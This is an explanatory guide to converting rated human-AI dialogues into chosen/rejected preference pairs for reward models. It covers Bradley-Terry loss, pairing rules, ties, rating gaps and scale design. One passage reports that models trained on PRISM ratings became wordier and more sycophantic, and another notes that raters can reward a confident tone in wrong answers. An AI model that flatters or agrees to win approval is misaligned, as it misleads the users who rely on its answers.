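# Constructing reward-model preference data from rated human-AI dialogues

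## Rated dialogues, reward models and preference pairs

People who talk with an AI system can score its responses by pressing a thumbs-up, picking a number or moving a slider. Developers can use these scores to train a *reward model*, which takes a response and its *context* (the prompt and every earlier turn of the dialogue) and returns a number that predicts human approval. Most reward models, however, learn from *preference pairs*, which are two responses to the same context, one labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Developers must therefore first convert the scores into pairs, and different methods produce different data.

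### What a reward model is for

Reward models are part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a system towards goals that people can recognise but cannot write down as a formula. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers start with a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them. Finally, the language model answers a large set of prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers can also use a reward model without the third step, by sampling several answers to one prompt and keeping the one with the highest reward.

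Reward models are useful because human attention is scarce. Reinforcement learning can consume hundreds or thousands of hours of a system's experience, and Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, judged that having a person score all of it would take far too much time. They instead trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents using rewards from a model that learned to predict human judgements. Contractors compared pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, typically taking three to five seconds per pair. Each experiment needed only half an hour to five hours of human time because the model supplied all the other scores.

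Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because they found that people in some domains could compare two clips more easily than score one on an absolute scale, and that comparisons were just as useful for training the predictor. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that pairs are mathematically convenient because they fit naturally into existing probability models of choice. However, a comparison label is only relative, so both responses in a pair may be wrong. Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that the chosen response is often just better than the alternatives on the screen.

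### The Bradley-Terry model

To learn from pairs, a developer needs a rule that connects two rewards with one choice. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on the strengths of players in a tournament and to a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry. Write r(x, A) for the reward of response A in context x. The model then assumes

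P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ, or sigmoid, turns any difference in reward into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give 50%, and the probability climbs towards 1 as A's lead grows. Chess ratings similarly use the difference between two players' ratings to predict who will win.

Training looks for rewards that make the observed choices probable. For each pair the developer computes a loss, a penalty that training tries to reduce:

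loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

Suppose the reward model gives the chosen response 1.5 and the rejected one 0.5. The difference is 1, so the probability of the actual choice is σ(1), or about 0.73, and the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31 (with natural logarithms). If the scores were swapped, the difference would be −1, the probability 0.27 and the loss 1.31. Training would push to widen the difference in both cases, but most of the correction goes to pairs that the model has in the wrong order, because the strength of the push equals one minus the probability. That is 0.27 in the correct case, 0.73 in the mistaken one, and only 0.02 at a correct difference of 4.

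The push never quite reaches zero, so a larger difference always fits a single pair slightly better. Disagreement among labels limits how large the difference gets. If 73 of 100 people choose A over B, the total loss is smallest when the difference is log(73/27), or almost exactly 1. Disagreement on that scale is normal. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, the people who labelled the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

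The Bradley-Terry model relies on assumptions about people that can fail. It implies that the chance of a rater making a mistake approaches zero as the gap in quality between two responses grows. Real raters sometimes make mistakes even on easy cases, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. The model also implies that preferences follow one consistent order. Fang and colleagues give the example of rock-paper-scissors, where each option beats one rival and loses to the other, so no set of scores can reproduce the results.

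### Why a pair is informative only within its context

Adding 100 to both of the rewards above, 1.5 and 0.5, leaves the difference at 1, the probability at 0.73 and the loss at 0.31, so the two sets of rewards can't be distinguished using any preference pair.

The same holds if the added constant is different for every context. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a method for training a language model on pairs without a separate reward model, puts this as a definition: two reward functions r and r′ are equivalent if r(x, y) − r′(x, y) = f(x) for some function f of the prompt alone. The proof takes one line. For two responses A and B to the same prompt,

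[r(x, A) + f(x)] − [r(x, B) + f(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B),

and f(x) has gone. Equivalent reward functions predict identical preferences. They also lead to the same best language model in the standard RLHF set-up, since a bonus that every answer to a prompt receives gives no reason to write one answer over another. Developers who want a fixed zero point have to choose one themselves. The InstructGPT researchers shifted their rewards so that answers written by their human labellers averaged zero.

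Fang and colleagues note that scores for a set of items become comparable only if a chain of comparisons connects them. In ordinary RLHF data, responses are compared only with other responses to the same prompt, so no chain connects responses to different prompts. A trained reward model will still score a cake recipe above or below a legal explanation, but no label compares the two, so the ordering comes from how the neural network generalises.

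If a person rates a recipe 80 and a legal explanation 40, the two ratings don't make a preference pair, because the gap may reflect the questions or the person's mood as much as the answers.

### Ordinal and cardinal information

A preference pair records which of two responses was preferred, which is *ordinal* information. *Cardinal* information also includes how much better one response is. In an example from *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025), someone picks apples over oranges and bananas over grapes. These two choices do not show which preference is stronger.

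The strength of a person's preferences can sometimes indicate how they would rank two options they never compared. If they strongly prefer A to C but only slightly prefer A to B, they probably prefer B to C. Strength also matters when a developer has to trade one improvement against another. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, imagine two models and three prompts. The first model wins one prompt by avoiding a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100 units to the user. The second wins the other two through stylistic improvements worth 0.2 units each. A count of wins favours the second model, two to one. Whitfill and Slocum prove more generally that no training method that uses only ordinal comparisons can pick the best available model for every possible set of preferences.

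Pairwise comparisons can in principle reveal how strong a preference is, because the Bradley-Terry model, if its assumptions hold, infers strength from how often people choose A over B. Whitfill and Slocum argue that real datasets usually hold only one comparison per pair of responses, which gives no frequency to work from. They also argue that frequency can mislead even where it exists, since it reflects how widely people share a preference rather than how much it matters. Nearly everyone would reject an answer with an obvious spelling mistake or one with dangerous medical advice, so the two flaws would look equally serious.

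Ratings are cardinal in form, so scores of 90 and 30 seem to show how much better one response is, not only which is better. It is less clear whether the numbers should be read that way. Whitfill and Slocum object that a response rated one out of five is not meaningfully a fifth as good as one rated five. Raters can also express the strength of a preference in a *direct comparison*, where they see two responses together and say which is better, using degrees such as "much better" and "slightly better". According to Lambert, developers commonly collect these graded comparisons and then discard the degrees before training.

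### What people rate

What gets rated also varies. Often it is a single response, as with the thumbs-up button in a chat application or the 1-to-7 quality scale that OpenAI's labellers used to evaluate InstructGPT.

A judgement can also cover one turn, meaning a user's message and all the candidate responses to it. For the InstructGPT reward model, labellers ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. Each ranking yields between 6 and 36 preference pairs, all with the same context.

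People can also rate a whole conversation. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), participants held conversations with four models side by side and then rated each conversation from 0 to 100. Such a score may capture things that show only over several turns, such as whether the model kept track of what the person wanted. But it doesn't rate any particular response, and two conversations that open with the same message usually have different contexts by the user's second message, so conversation ratings are much harder to turn into pairs than response ratings.

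### One record of a rated dialogue

PRISM, the dataset that the *PRISM-X* participants first contributed to, is an example of response ratings in practice. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries in late 2023 and asked them to talk with 21 language models, partly about their values and subjects that people in their communities disagree on.

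A participant wrote an opening prompt and received responses from up to four models. Under each response was a slider running from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored its position as a number from 1 to 100 but did not show the number, so that one score would not anchor the next. The model with the highest score stayed for the rest of the conversation, with a random draw in case of a tie. At every later turn that model produced two responses to the participant's new message, differing only through the randomness with which language models pick their words, and the participant rated both. Here is an invented record of the first two turns:

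| Turn | Context | Source of response | Stored score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opening prompt | Model A | 84 |
| 1 | Opening prompt | Model B | 71 |
| 1 | Opening prompt | Model C | 69 |
| 1 | Opening prompt | Model D | 22 |
| 2 | Opening prompt, A's response, second message | Model A, first sample | 78 |
| 2 | Opening prompt, A's response, second message | Model A, second sample | 74 |

The responses rated 84 and 22 points can form a preference pair because they share a context. The same model wrote the responses rated 84 and 74, but they answer different messages and so cannot be paired.

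The full dataset has 8,011 conversations, 27,172 turns and 68,371 rated "utterances", its term for one human message with one model response and that response's score. All 1,500 participants filled in an opening survey, but only 1,396 appear in the ratings. Opening turns have at most four responses each, so more than half of the rated responses come from later turns. In those turns, participants chose between two samples from one model, and Kirk and colleagues report that the responses were more alike and their scores closer together.

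One reason Kirk and colleagues give for collecting scores, even when the training method needs pairs, is that "ratings can be converted to rankings but not vice versa". The scores in the first turn of the table give the order A, B, C, D, but scores of 84, 83, 82 and 81 would give the same order, so the original scores can't be recovered from the order alone. Keeping the ratings lets researchers use either scores or rankings later. Kirk and colleagues concede that scoring takes more mental effort than choosing, which adds noise, and that one person's 70 may not mean the same as another's.

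Researchers already use ratings to train models. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues trained models on preferences from PRISM and invited 530 of the original participants back to try them without knowing which was which. The participants preferred the new models to the generic model used as the starting point. The new models were also wordier and more sycophantic (readier to flatter and agree).

Converting a record like the one above into preference pairs requires deciding which responses to pair, how to handle ties and near-ties, and whether to keep the size of the gap between two ratings. A more basic question is whether the ratings are good enough to use as training labels at all. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a rater may reward a confident tone even when the answer is wrong. A *converted pair*, which is a preference inferred from two separate ratings, will pass that mistake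 on to the reward model.

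## Turning ratings into chosen and rejected responses

Suppose one person reads four responses to the same prompt and rates them 82, 79, 40 and 12 out of 100. Call the responses A, B, C and D. Depending on the developer's rules, those four numbers can yield six preference pairs or only one. The conversion has eight steps:

1. Group the responses that share both a rater and an identical context.
2. Remove unusable ratings.
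3. List the possible pairs within each group.
4. Label the higher-rated response in each pair "chosen" and the other "rejected".
5. Drop ties, or encode them as ties.
6. Drop pairs whose rating gap is below a minimum.
7. Give each remaining pair a weight.
8. Split the data into training and test sets.

Unusable ratings include scores for empty or broken responses, sliders that the rater never moved, and scores from people who seem to answer at random. Two samples from one model can also be identical, and any difference between their ratings is then noise. Unusable ratings are removed before pairing because each one affects several pairs. For example, if a rater means to give the best of four responses 92 but enters 12, making it the lowest rated, three of the six pairs will have the wrong response labeled as chosen.

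### What each pairing rule keeps

A group of n responses has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so four responses have six. In the example, the rating gaps are 3 points (A over B), 42 (A over C), 70 (A over D), 39 (B over C), 67 (B over D) and 28 (C over D).

The choice of pairs changes what the reward model learns about each response. At the start of training, when all four rewards are equal, every pair pushes its chosen response up and its rejected response down with a strength of 0.5. Adding up the pushes gives:

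| Rule | Pairs kept | Push on A | Push on B | Push on C | Push on D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 6 | +1.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Minimum gap of 10 | 5 | +1 | +1 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Minimum gap of 30 | 4 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Best against worst | 1 | +0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

Using all pairs keeps the full order but gives a 3-point lead and a 70-point lead the same label. A minimum gap of 10 drops A over B, an order that a slight movement of the slider could have reversed. A minimum gap of 30 also drops C over D, leaving only the distinction between two good responses and two bad ones. Pairing only the best response with the worst keeps the clearest label but loses the information about B and C, including the fact that B is nearly as good as A.

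Some developers instead pair the best response with a randomly drawn lower-rated one. This still gives one pair per prompt, and over many prompts it also covers the mid-rated responses. In this example, the method has a one-in-three chance of drawing B, which would produce the least certain of the six labels.

### Which responses can share a pair

Ratings from different prompts or turns can't form a pair because their contexts differ. The context also includes instructions the rater never saw. In PRISM, Kirk and colleagues instructed the models to answer in 50 words or fewer. A researcher who adds ratings collected without that limit should group them separately, even where the visible prompts match.

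Pairing ratings from different people is also risky. Suppose each rating is the response's quality q plus a personal offset b, which is high for lenient raters and low for harsh ones. When one person rates both responses, the gap is

(q_A + b) − (q_B + b) = q_A − q_B,

and the offset cancels. When one person rates A and another rates B, the gap becomes q_A − q_B + (b₁ − b₂), so leniency can decide the label. A harsh rater might give A 55 while a lenient one gives B 70, even though both would prefer A.

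People also differ in how much of the scale they use. This can't change which response is chosen when the same person rated both, but it does change which pairs meet a minimum score gap. For example, a 30-point minimum excludes every pair from someone who keeps all their scores between 60 and 80.

It is safer to convert each rater's ratings into pairs separately, then pool the pairs. If two of three raters prefer A to B, the pool contains two pairs that favor A and one that favors B, which limits how far A's reward can rise above B's.

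Pooling still treats disagreement as noise around one shared preference. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) accounted for differences between raters instead. Groups of four or five people in the UK wrote short opinions on a question, such as whether to lower speed limits. A DeepMind language model used those opinions to draft statements that people with different political views might all accept, and each participant rated six of them for agreement and for quality on 7-point scales. The reward model received the question, one participant's opinion and one statement, so it could learn that one person may like a statement that another dislikes. Each training pair compared two statements that the same participant had rated.

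Later turns need separate thought, since they may exist only because an earlier response won. In PRISM, for example, only the top-rated model continued. A pair from turn two is still valid, because both responses answer the same message in the same context, but the contexts are a selected sample. In the running example, A would continue because it was rated three points higher than B, and a small movement of the slider would have led to a different conversation. Nothing would follow D, so a reward model trained on such data would get few dialogues in which the assistant has to recover from a bad answer.

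A's win at turn one also gives no label at turn two, because B, C and D never answered the second message and so there is no response to mark as rejected. Kirk and colleagues found narrower rating gaps in later turns, so requiring a minimum gap will tend to remove more pairs from those turns and overrepresent opening turns in the data.

### Ties

Exact ties should be fairly uncommon on a 100-point slider, because the rater has to hit the same position twice. Coarser labels produce many more. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) had a language model label answers to legal questions on properties such as correctness and support from the retrieved documents. They compared the labels of every two answers to the same question and documents. Only 1,220 of the 3,600 comparisons gave a pair, and the other two thirds tied. Some of these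 ties came from the comparison rule, which counted only whether a response declined to answer when the documents did not contain the answer, so two refusals always tied.

Ties are most common when the options are close. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) measured tie rates in Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and may declare a tie. The median tie rate was 11.4% among pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes, and 21.1% among the closely matched pairs, where the winner took at most 60% of those votes. Lee was studying model evaluation, and the voters compared answers directly, so these rates are only a rough guide to how often two separate ratings will tie.

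Dropping ties removes evidence that two options are about equal, which makes differences look larger. Lee measured each winner's lead over 50% and found that the 10th percentile, where contests are close, was 13.3 percentage points with ties dropped. Counting each tie as half a vote for each side cut this lead to 10.5 points, and counting every tie against one fixed model cut it to 9.3. Detecting these leads with 90% probability would take 186, 300 and 385 votes, respectively.

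Half-votes also work in reward-model training. If d is the reward of A minus the reward of B, a tie contributes

loss = −½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d),

which is smallest at d = 0. An encoded tie therefore pulls the two rewards together, while a dropped tie leaves their difference to whatever the network infers from other pairs.

Encoding a tie makes sense only if equal scores mean equal quality. A rater may give two responses the top score because the scale goes no higher, or may not have looked closely enough to tell them apart. In those cases, dropping the tie is more cautious.

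Breaking ties by storage order is worse than either option. Many programs return the first of several equal maxima, so if one model's response always comes first in the file, that model wins every tie it has for the top score. The reward model can then learn to favour that model's style.

### The minimum gap

Requiring a minimum gap between ratings means treating near-ties like ties, on the reasoning that noise is most likely to reverse small gaps. Bakker and colleagues tested this on human ratings.

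Participants rated every statement twice. The researchers first removed people whose repeated ratings disagreed too much, which left 1,028 of the 1,524 who contributed training data. Each remaining participant's six agreement ratings could give up to 15 pairs per question. The researchers then dropped every pair whose ratings differed by one point or less, such as "agree" and "strongly agree". This rule is in an appendix, while the paper's main text mentions only the removal of ties. Two rounds of data collection produced 6,639 and 3,795 training pairs.

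Bakker and colleagues also tried dropping only exact ties. The stricter rule led to faster training and better predictions, even on an evaluation set that still included pairs with one-point gaps. Keeping those pairs made the comparison fair. Applying the minimum gap to the test set as well makes the test easier, so accuracy can rise even if the model hasn't improved.

The smallest remaining gap, two points, is a third of the distance from 1 to 7, or about 33 points on a 100-point slider. The rule is therefore closer to the minimum of 30 in the running example than to the minimum of 10, although people may use a slider differently from seven labelled options.

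Experiments with deliberately corrupted labels suggest that close pairs have a large influence on the reward model. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human comparisons, after swapping "chosen" and "rejected" in 30% of the pairs. HH-RLHF contains no ratings, so the margin of a pair here is the difference between a reward model's scores for the two responses. Swapping the pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the reward signal, while swapping those with the largest margins left it largely intact. In the smaller of the two models Wu trained, the preference flip rate was 40% with the smallest-margin pairs swapped and 23% with the largest-margin pairs swapped.

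This supports a minimum rating gap if labels on close pairs are often wrong. It also suggests that correct labels on close pairs are valuable, and a minimum gap discards those too. If the rater is careful, A (82) over B (79) is the only one of the six pairs from which the reward model can learn the difference between a good answer and a slightly better one.

### Which pairs train best

Most experiments on pair selection use gaps between model-generated scores. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, come closest to the case of human ratings, because they used human labels and trained reward models. They point out that with single labels, a pair on which 55 of 100 people would choose A enters training with the same label as a pair on which 95 would. They show that the resulting error in the loss shrinks as preferences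 across the dataset become stronger and more uniform.

Researchers trained an initial reward model on HH-RLHF and ranked the pairs by the difference between the rewards it gave the chosen and rejected responses. They kept the top part of the ranking, trained a new reward model on it and used that model for reinforcement learning. The best results for three language models came from keeping 40%, 50% and 60% of the pairs. With Llama-2-7B, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the dataset's chosen responses 89.8% of the time, compared with 80.1% when the reward model had learned from all the pairs. Random samples of the pairs did no better than about 80%, so the gain came from selecting pairs by reward difference.

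There are two reasons to be cautious about the filter. It hardly changed the reward models' accuracy on held-out pairs, so the evidence for it rests mainly on GPT-4's verdicts. The gaps also came from a model trained on the same labels it was filtering, so a small gap may mean that the model failed to fit a label, even if the human rater had a strong preference.

Other experiments suggest that moderate gaps work better than the largest ones. In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a language model score responses from 0 to 9, then trained another language model on the resulting pairs with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). Training on pairs with a gap of 2 or 3 gave an average benchmark score 1.3 points higher than training on pairs with a gap of 1, and 5.4 points higher than training on pairs with a gap of 4 or more. Absolute quality made a bigger difference. Pairs whose chosen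 response scored at least 8 gave an average 9.4 points higher than pairs whose chosen response scored at most 6.

In the running example, these two findings support choosing different pairs. A gap of 2 or 3 on a nine-point range corresponds to roughly 22 to 33 points on the slider. Only C over D, with a gap of 28, falls within that range, and C and D are the two weakest responses.

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, tested best-against-worst pairs with many more responses, sampling up to 200 per prompt, scoring them with a reward model and training with DPO. Extra samples brought no steady improvement and sometimes made the results worse. The researchers then compared 21 combinations of positions in the score distribution, measuring win rate as how often an automatic evaluator preferred the trained model's answers to a reference model's. For one version of Llama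 3, pairing the best response with the worst gave a win rate of 43.1%. Replacing the worst response with one about two standard deviations below the mean raised it to 48.1%. Pairs whose scores were too close also did badly, with a win rate of 34.6% for responses two and one standard deviations above the mean.

The severity of this problem with the worst response depends on how many responses there are. If scores follow a normal distribution, the lowest of 200 lies on average about 2.7 standard deviations below the mean, but the lowest of four lies only about one below. With two to four responses, the rejected response will rarely be as extreme as those in Xiao and colleagues' experiment. The bigger drawback of pairing the best with the worst is then that it discards the middle responses.

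Of these experiments, only the one by Bakker and colleagues used human ratings for both the labels and the gaps and then trained a reward model. Their result supports dropping near-ties but doesn't show whether the gap should have an upper limit. A developer with human ratings will have to compare thresholds on those ratings, using the same test set for each.

Selection can also introduce a pattern unrelated to quality. He et al. took every chosen response from the model they were training and every rejected one from other models. The average benchmark score was 23.4, compared with 29.4 when they mixed the sources. The reverse arrangement scored 15.9. They suspect that the model learned to recognise the source of a response.

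Franzone and colleagues had a similar problem with length, because refusals are often much shorter than answers. After they rewrote responses to make the lengths more similar, the accuracy of one model trained on their pairs rose from 61.9% to 81.8%. Developers can look for such patterns by comparing the length and source of chosen and rejected responses across the converted dataset.

### Pairs that share a response

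The six pairs in the running example contain less information than six independent comparisons. The gap between A and C, 42, is the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. Six independent labels could come out in 2⁶ = 64 ways, but four responses can be ordered in only 24 ways. An error in one rating can also affect three labels. The pairs are therefore correlated, and a developer who counts them as six independent observations will overestimate how much data there is.

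Correlation also makes overfitting more likely, where the model memorises its training examples instead of learning general patterns. Each of the four responses appears in three pairs, so if the developer shuffles all the pairs into one list, a single pass over it (an epoch) trains on every response three times. With nine responses per prompt, an epoch would train on each response eight times.

When OpenAI's researchers trained the reward model for InstructGPT in 2022, a single pass over shuffled pairs was enough to make it overfit. They fixed this by putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same batch and averaging their losses. The model then scores each response once and uses that score in every pair, so four responses need four evaluations instead of twelve. The researchers reported much better accuracy on held-out data.

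Bakker and colleagues kept the pairs separate and stopped training early, after 0.5 epochs in the first round and 0.8 in the second, when the reward model began to overfit. They attribute the overfitting to the many pairs that share statements. By then, the model had trained on most of the statements several times, though not yet on every pair.

Averaging the losses within a prompt also changes how much each prompt counts, because it weights each pair by one divided by the number of pairs for that prompt. Without these weights, prompts with more responses count more. In PRISM, an opening turn with four responses gives six pairs, while a later turn with two responses gives one. The dataset's totals imply that opening turns would supply roughly 70% of all pairs. If every turn counted equally, opening turns would have about 30% of the total weight.

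Developers can choose the balance between opening and later turns to suit the product, since no balance is correct in itself. Opening turns compare different models and have wider rating gaps, so their labels are probably clearer. Later turns show how people judge responses mid-conversation. Developers can also cap each participant's total weight so that a few very active people do not dominate the data.

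Correlated pairs can also make a test too easy. Suppose a developer shuffles the six pairs and puts A over C in the test set, while A over B and B over C stay in the training set. The right answer then follows from the training labels, so the test is a poor measure of how well the reward model judges new responses. Separate turns can leak in the same way, because turn two's context contains the full text of A. All pairs from one conversation should therefore go in the same set.

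Splitting by participant is stricter. When each conversation belongs to one person, it keeps conversations whole and also tests whether the reward model can predict new people's preferences. But it isn't enough when several people rate the same responses, as the groups in Bakker and colleagues' study did. Bakker and colleagues split the reward-model data by question, with 80% for training and 20% for validation. For the final evaluations, they recruited new participants and used questions outside the training set, including 302 on topics they had held back entirely.

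### The UltraFeedback error

Even a sensible pairing rule fails if it is applied to the wrong score. In UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset released in 2023, GPT-4 rated several responses to each prompt for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and wrote a critique of each with an overall score. The developers of Zephyr, an open chat model, used a version with one chosen and one rejected response per prompt, based on the overall score.

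Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling tools, examined that version while preparing to train its own model. According to Argilla's *Introducing Notus*, the responses with higher overall scores tended to come from less powerful models. Argilla compared the critiques with the scores and found responses with a highly negative critique but an overall score of 10, the maximum. It identified hundreds of such cases, reported the bug, and later narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 examples. In any of these examples, a rule that picks the highest-scoring response could mark a bad one as chosen.

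Argilla rebuilt the pairs by averaging each response's four separate ratings. It took the response with the highest average as chosen and drew the rejected response at random from those with a lower average. Argilla reports that this changed the chosen response in around 30,000 of about 63,000 examples.

The scoring bug seems to explain only a small part of that change, though Wu attributes all of it to the bug. If about 2,000 examples had a faulty score, correcting them could change the chosen response in at most about 2,000 cases. Most of the other 28,000 changes must have come from using the average of four ratings instead of the overall score. The two measures often gave different responses the highest score, even where nobody had found an error.

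Averaging the ratings also treats every criterion as equally important. Suppose one response gets 5, 5, 5 and 1, with the 1 for honesty, and another gets 4 on all four criteria. Both average 4, so they tie, although many people would reject the dishonest one. *Helpful or Safe?* (2026) makes the related point about UltraFeedback that when helpfulness conflicts with safety, a single chosen-or-rejected label has to favour one of them.

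Argilla trained Notus on the new pairs and says it differs from Zephyr only in its preference data. Notus scored higher than Zephyr on AlpacaEval, an automatic test of how well models follow instructions. The new pairs included both the bug fix and the new averaging rule, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each contributed.

Reward models are usually measured by how often they pick the chosen response in held-out pairs, and errors like this are hard to see in that accuracy. In Wu's experiments, randomly swapping 10% of the training labels lowered it by only 0.9 percentage points. For the smaller model, swapping about 16% halved the average difference between chosen and rejected rewards, while accuracy stayed above 61% even with 30% swapped. If the test pairs come from the same faulty conversion, they contain the same errors, and a reward model can score well by reproducing them.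 Argilla found the UltraFeedback bug by reading the critiques.

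## Designing the rating scale

The design of a rating scale affects which preference pairs a developer can later build from the ratings. In the running example, response A scored 82 and response B scored 79 on a 100-point scale. On a five-star scale, the same rater would probably have given both responses four stars, leaving a tie.

### How many points

Scales with fewer points produce more ties. If raters used every point equally often and the two ratings were unrelated, the chance of a tie would be one divided by the number of points. That is 50% for thumbs up or down, 20% for five points and 1% for a hundred. Real ratings tie more often, because people favour some points and because responses to the same prompt are often about equally good.

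People may also use fewer points than the scale offers. Sharma, Vats and colleagues (2026), in *IntelliAsk*, trained a reward model to judge the questions that reviewers ask about scientific papers. In a pilot, the researchers scored questions from 1 to 5 for effort, evidence and grounding in the paper. A quarter of the way through, over 85% of the ratings were either 1 or 5. Two unrelated ratings with that distribution would tie at least 36% of the time, even if 1s and 5s were equally common. For the main study, the researchers switched to scoring each quality 0 or 1. These were experts judging peer-review questions, so people rating dialogues may use the middle of the scale more.

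Ties are rare on a fine scale, but small gaps between ratings may only reflect rating error. Suppose the error in each slider rating, relative to the rater's real judgement, has a standard deviation of about 5 points. The errors of two ratings combine, so the gap between them has a standard deviation of about 7 points (5 × √2). If the rater really thinks A is 3 points better than B, the ratings will come out in the wrong order about a third of the time. With a real difference of 20 points, the order is wrong in about one in 400 pairs.

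Coarse scales have the same problem at the boundaries between points. If a rater rounds judgements from 0 to 100 to seven evenly spaced points, 74 and 76 become 5 and 6, while 76 and 91 both become 6. The developer then gets a pair from a difference of 2 and a tie from a difference of 15. With a slider, the developer can decide after collecting the data how small a gap to treat as a tie. Kirk and colleagues, for instance, used a threshold of 5 points when they ranked the models in PRISM.

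Survey researchers have argued for a century about the best number of points. In *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, Preston and Colman (2000) had 149 people, mostly students, rate a shop or restaurant on scales of 2 to 11 points and on a 101-point scale. One to three weeks later, 129 of them repeated the questionnaire. In *How continuous is continuous enough?*, Yang, Sung and Chou (2026) had 3,434 Taiwanese school students rate career interests in formats from five points to a slider. They measured reliability by how precisely ten answers placed a student on one type of interest, not by whether students gave the same answer twice.

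| Scale | Ties if raters use all points equally | Preston and Colman: correlation between first and second ratings | Yang and colleagues: reliability for the least and most reliable interest type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 20% | 0.91 | 0.626 and 0.803 |
| 7 points | 14% | 0.93 | 0.729 and 0.853 |
| 9 points | 11% | 0.94 | 0.765 and 0.870 |
| 101 points | 1% | 0.90 | 0.835 and 0.887 |
| Slider | Almost none | Not included | 0.841 and 0.902 |

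Both studies found that going from five points to seven helps and that further points add less. Yang and colleagues found that the gains start to shrink between seven and eight points. The results differ for very fine scales. In the older study, where people had to write down a number, reliability fell slightly at 101 points, but in the newer one it was highest for the 101-point scale and the slider. Yang and colleagues suggest that older statistical methods underestimated the reliability of continuous scales, partly because researchers often grouped slider positions into categories before analysing them.

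In the simulations, finer scales helped most when there were few answers to combine. With 11 questions and 200 people, replacing a seven-point scale with a continuous one raised reliability from 0.848 to 0.856, while with 61 questions the gain was only 0.002. A preference pair uses only two ratings, which is a reason to use a finer scale, although the simulations did not test so few.

Other evidence favours fewer points. *Literature review to assemble the evidence for response scales*, on questionnaires that patients fill in about their health, describes an analysis in which four to six options worked best. With more than six, the analysts usually had to merge neighbouring options. Preston and Colman's respondents also found the 101-point scale the slowest and hardest to use. But they rated it 79 out of 100 for letting them express their feelings adequately, compared with 18 for the two-point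 scale.

*What Is Missing* (2026), a paper on preference data, cites Preston and Colman to justify a scale of 1 to 10 and argues that more points would add little information. That is a reasonable choice for a scale with visible steps. The case for a slider is that it records differences a coarse scale would lose, and the developer can still merge the slider's points later.

### Labels, numbers and sliders

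Labels change how often people pick each point. In *The Effect of Rating Scale Format on Response Styles*, Weijters, Cabooter and Schillewaert (2010) randomly assigned 1,207 Belgian men to eight versions of a survey with four to seven points. Half the versions labelled every point and half labelled only the ends. Labelling every point led to more agreement and fewer extreme answers, and fewer people gave the same answer to a statement and its opposite. Adding a midpoint had the same three effects. The share who agreed with statements about trying or buying a product ranged from 22.6% to 60.6% across the formats.

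If a dataset uses one format, such a shift has little effect on which response in a pair is preferred, since it affects both responses. It matters more if a developer merges datasets with different formats, or keeps only pairs whose chosen response scores above a fixed level. Labeling every point should also reduce ties at the top and bottom of the scale, but it moves those ratings to the inner points, where they can still tie.

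The best way to label the scale may depend on how the developer will use the ratings. In *Response Styles in Survey Research*, Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas report that Weijters and colleagues recommend labelling every point when reporting averages or percentages, because the answers are easier to interpret. Weijters and colleagues recommend labelling only the ends when estimating linear relationships, because people then use the scale more linearly. By analogy, full labels suit a developer who wants to know whether a response was acceptable, and end labels suit one who wants to use the size of the gap between two ratings.

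The numbers printed on a scale also affect people's answers. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) describes an experiment in which people chose the lower half of a scale less often when it ran from −5 to +5 than when it ran from 0 to 10, though the end labels were the same. Layout can affect answers too. In four experiments by Weijters, Millet and Cabooter, reported in *Extremity in horizontal and vertical Likert scale format responses*, people gave more extreme answers on vertical scales than on horizontal ones.

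A slider, or *visual analogue scale*, has no steps, while a *Likert scale* has a few ordered points. On a Likert scale, the step from 3 to 4 may not mean the same as the step from 6 to 7. *The Visual Analogue Scale for Rating, Ranking and Paired-Comparison (VAS-RRP)* argues that a slider allows finer answers and may come closer to a true measurement, in which equal distances mean equal differences.

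In practice, seven-point scales and sliders give broadly similar results. *Comparing Likert and visual analogue scales in ecological momentary assessment* randomly assigned university students to one or the other for two weeks of short surveys on their phones. Slider answers had higher averages and were less skewed. The higher average cancels out within a pair. Because slider answers bunch less at one end of the scale, they should produce fewer ties at that end.

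PRISM's slider hides the number so that earlier scores don't influence later ones, including scores in other conversations. Raters who see numbers may also favour round ones, which creates ties. But raters who can't see the number can't easily repeat a score on purpose, so two responses they consider equal will usually be a few points apart. Preference pairs therefore need a minimum score gap. Every PRISM participant saw the same kind of slider, so the data can't show how much difference hiding the number made.

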